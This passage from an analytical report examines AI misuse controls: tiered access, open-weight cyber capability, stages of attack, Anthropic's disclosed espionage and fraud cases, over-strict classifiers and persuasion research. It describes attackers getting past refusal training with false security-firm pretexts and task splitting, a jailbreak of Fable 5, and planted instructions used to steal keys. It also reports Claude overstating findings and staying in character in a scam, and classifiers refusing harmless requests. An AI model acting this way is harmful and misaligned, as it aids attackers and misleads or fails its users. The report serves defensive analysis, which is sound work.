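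Using one model saves Anthropic from training and maintaining two, but it means everyone who uses Fable 5.1 is using a model with the abilities of Mythos 5.1. An attacker who gets past the classifiers can use those abilities without having to deceive anyone at admission, so restricting access to them depends on how well the classifiers work. A separate model that lacked the restricted knowledge would not have this weakness.

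### Stolen accounts, privacy and exclusion

A tier belongs to an account, so an attacker can avoid the admission check by taking over an account that has already passed it. OpenAI's main defence is stronger login security. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, from 1 September 2026, individual members must log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to standard access. The secret key stays on a physical device and works only with the genuine site, so a member can't type it into a phishing page. This protects well against stolen passwords, but not against a member who lends out the device or whose computer an attacker already controls.

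Shared accounts are harder to prevent. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) noted that an earlier OpenAI identity check verified organisations, not individual users. Daybreak lets an organisation restrict access to certain employees, but the organisation still chooses them. OpenAI forbids members to resell their access or pass it on to customers. It says approved partners in a separate programme can build its cyber models into security products and services. Those partners then presumably make some of the judgements about who should benefit from the models.

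Verification also links a person's legal identity to sensitive questions. A leak could reveal which weaknesses a company's security team was investigating. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring tools that protect users' privacy, but in practice privacy and misuse monitoring often conflict. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that Anthropic's compulsory 30-day retention brought safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". Systems such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reduce what the provider holds, but they do not remove the record of who applied for access and why.

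The harm of excluding legitimate users became clear in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with a leading US model, but its guardrails got in the way. The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face complained that guarded models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders had also faced high refusal rates.

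Tiered access is meant to supply this missing distinction, but a team has to get approval before it needs the access. Large firms can prepare an application in advance, but a hospital with one part-time security employee may not know the scheme exists until it is under attack. Wybitul suggests temporary manual approval for people who cannot get the usual certificates, such as researchers in countries that do not issue them. That would help, though each exception also gives attackers another false claim they can make to the reviewer.

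Tiered access also gives the provider power over its customers. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) describes the release of Fable 5 as partly "a market access decision", because the provider decides which customers can use abilities that others cannot. A criterion such as strengthening the cybersecurity ecosystem leaves the provider a lot of discretion and may favour organisations it already knows. OpenAI says that nobody can secure access simply by buying it, but the company still has discretion over who gets access. An earlier version of Wybitul's paper proposes published requirements and independent verifiers. These would make arbitrary refusals easier to challenge, but the provider would still write the requirements unless a regulator did.

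### What open-weight models leave of these controls

These controls depend on the provider running the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer gives up by publishing a model's parameters: monitoring use, updating safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing the model. The loss is permanent, because anyone may have kept a copy. Developers can still filter dangerous material out of the training data, but refusal training is a weak barrier. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times.

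How much tiered access can achieve therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The estimate uses an index combining many tests of general ability.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to the closed model that performed most similarly. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2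 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

Estimates for its successor, GLM-5.3, disagree more. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST estimates the gap at about four months, and that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in a test by Anthropic, compared with 14% for Mythos. The gap looks larger in longer simulated operations. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. An open model may therefore be nearly level at one stage of an attack but well behind at carrying out a whole attack.

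These lags measure the age of the closed models that open models have already matched, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months did hold for those two, open models would reach their level between August and November 2026. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, would be close to that level by Anthropic's test but not by Barry's estimate. Users can also narrow the gap without a new model, and Lawfare observes that vulnerability researchers are getting better at using the open ones.

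Controls on hosted models are worth having during the lag, and attackers still use hosted models even though open ones exist. Providers are holding back considerable abilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the test indicates what people could attempt without anyone's permission once an open model reached the same level. It does not show that the models could defeat an alert organisation, because no security staff were defending the network.

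AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Its value depends on how many defenders the providers admit and how soon. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could help an intruder gain greater control of a computer. If developers fix these vulnerabilities before open models can find them, attackers will have fewer to exploit, but only on computers whose owners install the updates.

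## Cyber misuse: which parts pass through a software boundary

To use a vulnerability, an attacker has to connect to a computer that has it. The connection crosses an interface that the victim owns, where the victim can apply fixed rules without knowing whether a person or an AI agent is connecting. Other parts of an attack, such as studying the target or writing a program, produce text that the attacker can use elsewhere, and the victim may never observe this work.

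### The stages of an attack

The table divides an attack into six broad stages. Real attacks often repeat or skip some of them.

| Stage | Text to take away, or action on a network? | Who owns the interface it crosses | What a fixed rule can check there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Mostly text, but probing a system is a network action | The model provider for questions, the target for probes | Account and number of requests at the provider, source and number of connections at the target |
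| Writing code | Text | The model provider, or only the attacker if the model is open-weight | Whether the account may use the model |
| Contacting a target | Text, then delivery of a message | The mail or messaging service and the recipient's employer | Sender's address, number of messages, type of attachment |
| Entering the target | Network action | The target, or the company that runs its logins | Password, physical login device, permissions |
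| Moving data | Network action | The target, then whoever stores the data | Destination, amount, permissions of the account |
| Extortion | Text, then a payment | The messaging service and the bank or currency exchange | Recipient and amount |

Attackers seem to use AI most often to write code, a step that gives the victim nothing to check. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tooling, such as malware.

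Use at the other stages may be growing. According to AESOP Academy (2026), AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6% in the same data, while the use of AI to find accounts inside systems that attackers had already entered rose by 8.9%. If the shift is real, more AI activity is taking place on victims' own networks. But the data include only misuse that Anthropic caught, so a change in what its systems detect could produce the same figures.

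### Three ways to run an agent

Rescorla notes that an agent's tools can run on the provider's computers, the user's, or both. Where they run largely determines how well capability restriction works, because only the party that runs a tool can refuse to run it.

#### An employee's agent in a company sandbox

The company runs the harness, owns the network and decides which addresses the agent may reach, so the sandbox blocks the connection to the stranger's server however the employee words the request.

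The United States and its allies relied on controls of this kind in their spring 2026 guidance on agents. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the guidance strongly recommends against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

Capability restriction is strong here, but the employee can still copy code from the screen and run it at home. The employee can also misuse whatever the agent has permission to reach, such as a customer database the agent needs for its normal work.

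#### An agent hosted by the AI provider

Some providers run the tools as well as the model, so the agent's programs execute in a sandbox on the provider's computers. The provider can cut that sandbox off from the internet, which prevents anyone from using it to attack a stranger's computer.

Many customers, however, want an agent that can work on their own servers. A rule that allows this but still prevents attacks has to distinguish a customer's server from somebody else's. The provider could first ask the customer to place a code on the server, much as companies that issue website certificates do. Software could then check that the customer controls the server, which is part of establishing that the work is authorised, although an intruder who already controlled the server could also pass the check.

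A customer can also copy a program out of the hosted sandbox and run it elsewhere. The restriction is still useful because it keeps the provider's computers out of the attack and makes the attacker supply the tools and connection.

#### An attacker's own harness

In this arrangement, the provider supplies only the model, over the internet, and the attacker's software runs the tools on a computer that the attacker controls. The provider therefore cannot refuse to run the tool calls. It can refuse to return the model's text, but to decide whether to do so, it has to judge what the text is for.

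The remaining code-enforced controls, such as a limit on the number of requests, apply to the account. Even these are weaker if someone steals an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer's software, because the thief's requests appear to the provider to come from the customer.

Who wrote the harness makes little difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and edit files on the user's own machine, and an attacker who runs it there can approve any action that requires permission.

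A good harness can also partly make up for a weaker model. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that a company in Prague replicated the few cyber capabilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify, using a more sophisticated harness and a much smaller, cheaper model. An attacker who loses access to one model may therefore be able to continue by connecting the same harness to another.

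### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's disclosures are the most detailed public evidence about this third arrangement. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, though people still directed its steps. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

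Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation with much less human involvement. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

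The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, which worked roughly as follows:

1. A person entered a target.
2. The framework divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude.
3. Claude examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them.
4. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
5. Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tested where they worked, and searched the victim's databases.
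6. A person approved the use of credentials on especially sensitive systems and made the final decision about which data to take.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Anthropic gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as an informed guess.

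The attackers got past the model's refusal training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Each task also looked legitimate on its own, and the plan for combining the tasks stayed in the attackers' framework. This resembles the mosaic attack that Glukhov and colleagues describe, in which a person splits a forbidden request into permitted ones.

A permission check could not have helped Anthropic, because the attackers ran the tools, most of which were ordinary security-testing programs. Their sustained activity revealed them. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Software can count requests, but a busy, honest company may also send thousands, so somebody still had to judge what these were for.

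Anthropic detected the activity too late to prevent the confirmed intrusions. It then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. The report names Claude Code but not the version of the model behind it.

Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

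### The cases disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. (It also includes scams and influence operations.) These are its five main cyber cases:

| Who acted | What the model did | What Anthropic says resulted |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation | Ran phishing systems, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and mail records taken from at least eight |
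| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Explored victims' systems and extracted data | More than a terabyte taken from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customer organisations taken from another company |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Searched for unknown flaws in security products and examined foreign government networks | About 50 organisations targeted, and more than a dozen possible new flaws found in one month |
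| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Tested websites for weaknesses and attacked AI companies | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days, but no access to the unreleased Claude model that the attacker wanted |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist | Helped develop attack code and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that people often supervised these operations rather than carrying them out themselves. Automation varied widely. Agents working for the ShinyHunters affiliates did nearly all the work in one theft, while a person chose each target in the Russian operation. Anthropic adds that a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so a highly automated attack is not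 necessarily more harmful.

The cases support a weaker claim than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". They show skilled or semi-skilled people doing much more, but provide less evidence about complete beginners. One activist ran a campaign that would once have needed a team. But the activist also built a custom scanning tool, one of the undergraduates had been an intern at a security company, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts.

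#### Stolen keys

The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says all the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

These thefts weaken controls based on identity, because the account belongs to an approved customer. They also let criminals charge their attacks to someone else. A provider can make stolen accounts harder to use by accepting requests only from network addresses that the customer has listed, a fixed rule that OpenAI applies to GPT-6 Cyber. A thief would then have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

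#### How Anthropic found them, and with which models

Anthropic says little about how it discovered each cyber operation, though it explains this for the influence operations. It found the 832 banned accounts covered by its earlier analysis through automated safeguards and staff investigations. For the five cases above, outsiders cannot tell how much the classifiers contributed to detection, or how long each group worked before it was noticed.

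All five involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models and points to their safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers also had less opportunity to misuse these models. Fable became public only on 9 June 2026 and was unavailable for much of that month, and Mythos was open only to selected users. Some misuse may also have gone undetected. The attackers also did considerable damage without the strongest models.

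#### A company reporting on itself

Anthropic chose the cases and says they are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. It observes only the use of its own models. It also has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant, and WDBO notes that the company was planning a stock-market listing that autumn.

This is a reason to be cautious about the numbers and the broader claims, but not to dismiss the cases. A company gains little from admitting that attackers used its product to enter an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, or to steal the records of political party members and donors. Microsoft also provided some outside support in July 2026, when it published its own report on a method the Russian group used, which involved taking over hotel Wi-Fi systems. Anthropic's disclosures cannot show how many operations it missed.

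### Defences at the target

The September report's most useful finding for defenders is that the attacks relied on familiar methods: stolen credentials, outdated software, exposed services and phishing. Some attackers found new flaws, including one in the website software WordPress, but Anthropic says no operation depended on an entirely new technique.

Cyber misuse is more tractable than misuse through text or catastrophic misuse, mainly because its targets are software, which the owners can change. A software update cannot stop a person from believing a lie, and many steps towards a biological weapon happen in a laboratory. Four ordinary defences work the same way whether or not an AI system wrote the attack.

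Patching means installing a corrected version of a program. An exploit depends on a particular flaw, so it fails once a patch properly removes that flaw.

Authentication checks who is logging in. A stolen password is not enough if the login also requires a physical device. But authentication has to cover more than the password. The Russian group abused legitimate sign-in procedures for cloud email, and a ShinyHunters affiliate stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which a system issues after somebody has passed the check. Short expiry times limit how long stolen tokens are useful.

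Segmentation divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If the token had opened only one project, with no other route out of it, the attacker could not have got further by working faster. The same principle applies to a company's own AI systems. GTG-50020 obtained the API keys held in an AI company's automated testing environment by planting instructions there. It could not have obtained valuable keys this way if the environment had held none.

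Rate limits cap how much anyone can do in a given time. The activist's agents repeatedly queried an exposed search function and took about 140,000 records. At a limit of 100 records an hour for each network address, this would take 1,400 hours, or about 58 days, from a single address. An attacker with 100 addresses could do it in 14 hours, so the limit would only delay a determined thief, but the delay gives the owner time to notice.

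Some evidence suggests that targets' defences often hold. GTG-1002 succeeded against only a handful of about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed internal access to 14 of the activist's 42 targets. Some of the other attempts may have succeeded without Anthropic's knowledge, and the disclosures give no reasons for those that failed.

### When attackers move faster than defenders

The Russian case is the best counterevidence. Many security products recognise malware by comparing it with known examples. The group's agents checked whether any product had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until none did. Anthropic says a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get around such detections faster than defenders can produce them.

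Rebuilding malware to change its appearance mainly threatens defences that have to recognise an attack, which face much the same difficulty as a content classifier. It does not restore a flaw that a patch has removed or make a refused login succeed. An owner who relies on detection alone therefore has more reason to worry than one whose systems also block the actions the malware needs.

Patching can be too slow, because defenders can't fix a flaw until they know about it. GTG-10007 searched for unknown flaws around the clock, partly in the products that companies use to detect intruders. Publishing a patch also reveals to attackers where the flaw was. Criminals then race to exploit it on computers that haven't been updated, and AI makes them faster.

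Response time also matters, because some break-ins in the September report took two or three hours. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would find the data already stolen, whereas a permission check acts when the request is made. Anthropic points out that the lower cost of attacks makes smaller victims worth attacking. A small clinic or charity is less likely to have anyone who installs updates promptly.

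Rescorla thinks the situation currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, is somewhat more hopeful in the company's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*. He is encouraged by defenders using AI to find flaws before criminals do. He expects developers to keep losing the battle over guardrails, but thinks it is worth fighting.

These views are compatible, because a fix can work perfectly and still arrive too late. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are winning overall. It does suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how quickly defenders find and repair flaws, work that AI providers' safeguards can obstruct.

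### Blocked security research

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict classifiers for cybersecurity, and security professionals soon complained. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes a complaint from outside security, in which the model refused to answer a user's question about mitochondria, a basic part of the cell.

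Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, as it had expected. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin is easier to understand with the four categories that Anthropic later published:

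| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised tests that imitate a break-in, developing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, examining logs, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

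Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. Anthropic says the difference between their work and a crime is context, meaning who is doing it and with whose authority. A classifier cannot determine that from the text, so Anthropic blocks the whole category until it has better ways, such as verified access, to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

The US government worried that the safeguards were too weak, even as researchers complained that they were too strict. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Security experts warned in Scientific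 American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the restriction could backfire.

Anthropic found in tests that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described the behaviour as routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

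Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which makes matters worse for the researchers. It promises to refine the classifier but does not say how much more often this happens. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a defender without verified access may have to look for flaws with an Opus model. Some of the attackers in the September report were also using Opus models.

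## Misuse through text: fraud, influence operations and persuasion

A fraudulent message works when somebody reads and believes it, so the misuse may involve no forbidden tool call or network connection that software could block. This makes text misuse the hardest kind to control with fixed rules, at least for the company that provides the model.

### One payment reminder, two senders

Suppose the accounts clerk at a bakery receives this email:

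> Our invoice 2291 for £4,800 was due on 3 June. Please pay it by Friday to the account shown on the attached copy. If you have already paid, please ignore this message. Accounts Department, Larkfield Packaging

In one case, Larkfield's bookkeeper asked a model to write it. In the other, an impostor who had learned of the unpaid invoice gave the model the same instructions and got the same words. Several facts separate the two cases, but all of them are outside the text:

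| Fact | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Whether the sender works for Larkfield | Larkfield |
| Which mail server sent the message | The bakery's mail service |
| Who owns the account on the attached invoice | The bank that holds the account |
| Whether Larkfield has used that account before | The bakery, from its payment records |
| What the recipient does with the money | Nobody, until after the payment |

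Including the account number in the email would not help much, since the number doesn't show who owns the account. The model's provider has none of these records. It might notice that one customer has requested reminders in the names of 300 companies, but an honest bookkeeping service might make the same requests.

The bakery is in a much better position because its payment software can refuse to pay Larkfield at any account except the one on file until an employee has phoned Larkfield on a known number. This code-enforced control works however convincing the email is. It doesn't help if the supplier is new and has no account on file, or if the employee confirms the change without calling.

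### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a text does harm usually depends on how somebody uses it, and that the user decides how much of that context to give the model. A person with bad intent can leave out the incriminating part, which in a phishing attack is often the linked page or the attachment. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

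Making models truthful would not solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add misleading context.

They conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use the text. Examples are email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses and the detection of automated accounts on social media. They admit that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society, which has to pay for them and adapt.

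Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some interventions make sense at the level of the model. This argument is most convincing for content that is harmful in nearly any context, such as sexual material about children, which Narayanan and Kapoor also treat as an exception. They gave non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make its model refuse all nudes. Refusal can therefore be reasonable even when the model lacks the context, if wrongly refusing honest users does them little harm.

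Refusals also make misuse harder for careless offenders. Anthropic gives examples in its September 2026 report. In a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building phishing pages and spyware, but the operator had more success after splitting the work into smaller tasks.

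These people kept going after a refusal, and someone who gave up after the first one would be unlikely to appear in the report, so refusals may look weaker there than they are. But the report also describes a Turkish company that negotiated milder wording after Claude identified its dossier as political defamation, and that kind of persistence takes little effort.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is easier to investigate an account afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives. An analyst may have hundreds of requests to compare, and sometimes a published campaign to match them with. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a reason to prefer this approach. It places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

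### How well AI persuades

A fraudster or campaigner can write without AI, so the uplift from AI depends on how much better or cheaper its persuasion is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert humans in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They published their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

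| Human persuaders | Shift towards the proposal, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

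The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. A model that makes things up is therefore almost as useful to a fraudster as an accurate one.

A messaging service could use a fixed rule to cap the length and speed of messages. But an AI capped this way was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and software can hold thousands of these conversations at once. The cap would also annoy honest people who write long messages.

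In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is a large difference, but giving a few pence to a well-known charity is much easier than sending savings to a stranger.

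When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. This decline matters more to a political campaign than to a fraudster, who needs the victim to believe the story only until the payment goes through.

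In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages for seven days with human or AI partners who followed the same instructions for a romance scam. 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that popular safety filters detected none of the study's scam dialogues. This may be because a romance scam can consist mostly of friendly conversation until the request for money.

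### What influence operations reached

People in an experiment have agreed to take part in the conversation, but a covert political campaign has to find its own audience. Most of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report found little audience. Anthropic rated their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale, where Category One means that content stayed within one community on one platform.

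| Category | Who ran the operation | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| One | An operator in Kenya with a pro-government message | Batches of 50 tweets posing as spontaneous opinion |
| Two | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites |
| Two | A Turkish technology company | About 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics |
| Two | People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Fake personas and the impersonation of a real activist |
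| Three | Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas and posts in several languages |
| Three | One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented news stories, intended for livestreams |
| Three | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and testimony for the United Nations |
| Four | A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station |

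In the ninth operation, four people used Claude to prepare stories for Russian state media. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, while other material aired.

The widest reach came through radio and television stations that already had listeners and viewers. The French agency could produce articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. The ability to produce text easily apparently did not give these operations an audience.

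Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings don't show what they would have achieved. It also can't observe what happens after the text leaves its service, so it has to rely on public sources and other companies' data.

Reach is also a poor measure of harm when an operation targets only a few people. The Iranian opposition operation had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that Claude was writing the messages. The operation was only in Category Two, but somebody in Iran can be in serious danger after confiding in the wrong person.

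Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on evidence from outside any single text. They noticed the French network when its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. They learned of the Central African operation from a research group and of the Kenyan one from OpenAI. Software can compare texts and publication times, but ordinary newspapers also publish near-identical news agency reports within minutes of one another.

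### A dating scam with thousands of invented people

The scam case in the report had a much larger confirmed audience. A Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised their service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. This helped persuade users that the other profiles were real too. Anthropic does not say how much money the users lost.

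The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. Anthropic says the deception and the charges were "not visible from inside any exchange". In a small number of sampled conversations, some with users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. The missing context therefore explains most, but not all, of this failure.

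The studio also owned the apps, so any limits inside them would have been self-imposed. Apple and Google controlled the app stores, but the studio had built an interface that appeared only during app review. Even a sensible check in the right place can fail if the software's owner can tell when it is happening.

### Controls on distribution

Fixed rules can do more once somebody tries to deliver a text or collect the money.

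**Sending limits** cap the rate at which each account can send messages. Suppose one reminder in 1,000 succeeds. An impostor limited to 500 messages a day would find a victim about every two days, whereas one who could send 50,000 would find 50 a day. As with other rate limits, an impostor can get around the cap by using more accounts. Limits also do little against fraud that needs only a few messages. The dating apps had only about five known users for each persona, so no persona needed to contact an unusual number of people.

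**Sender authentication** prevents an impostor from using Larkfield's exact email address. Larkfield publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail and a public key for checking the mail's digital signatures. The bakery's mail service checks each message against these records and, if Larkfield has requested it in a published policy, rejects messages that fail. The check doesn't stop an impostor who registers a similar address, such as one with an extra hyphen, and authenticates it correctly. It also fails if the impostor has broken into Larkfield's real mailbox, because the message then comes from Larkfield's server.

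**Account verification** makes each new account harder to get, for example by requiring a phone number or an identity document. This matters most for operations that need many accounts, such as the Turkish company's network of about 1,000. But the Iranian state operators registered with foreign phone numbers, and the dating studio paid real people, who could have passed an identity check with their own documents. Verification also takes anonymity away from people who have good reasons for it, including dissidents.

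**Payment delays** target fraud at the last point where a bank can still stop the money. A bank might hold any payment above £1,000 to a new account for 24 hours. This gives the clerk time to phone Larkfield, but the delay only helps if someone uses it to check. A victim of a long romance scam may still confirm the payment the next day. Small purchases inside a dating app would never reach the limit, and honest customers would also have to wait for their large payments. Delays often can't be used against influence operations, because the reader makes no payment.

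**Provenance marks** show where content came from. A publisher can attach a signed record to an image or a document, and software can then detect any later change. Plain text is harder to mark this way, because anyone can copy the words without the record.

A developer can instead hide a statistical mark, or watermark, in the choice of words. Before each word, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and nudges the model towards one half. Marked text might then draw 75% of its words from the favoured half, compared with about 50% in other text. In a 200-word article, 150 or more favoured words would almost never occur by chance. In a 40-word message, about the length of the payment reminder, 30 or more would occur by chance in roughly one in 900 unmarked messages, which is far too often for a mail service that screens millions of messages.

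Rewording can remove a watermark, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Even a perfect watermark would show only that an AI wrote the text, so the reminder from Larkfield's bookkeeper would carry the same mark as the impostor's. Labels may not protect readers either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

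Rescorla sees more promise in helping legitimate publishers prove that content is theirs. Larkfield could sign its invoices, and a newspaper could sign its articles. This would expose a forged invoice only if the bakery expected a signature and checked it. Signing could also reduce trust in authentic content if the provenance record is incomplete or marked as falsified. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* reports that NIST found people distrust such content more than they would if it had no record at all.

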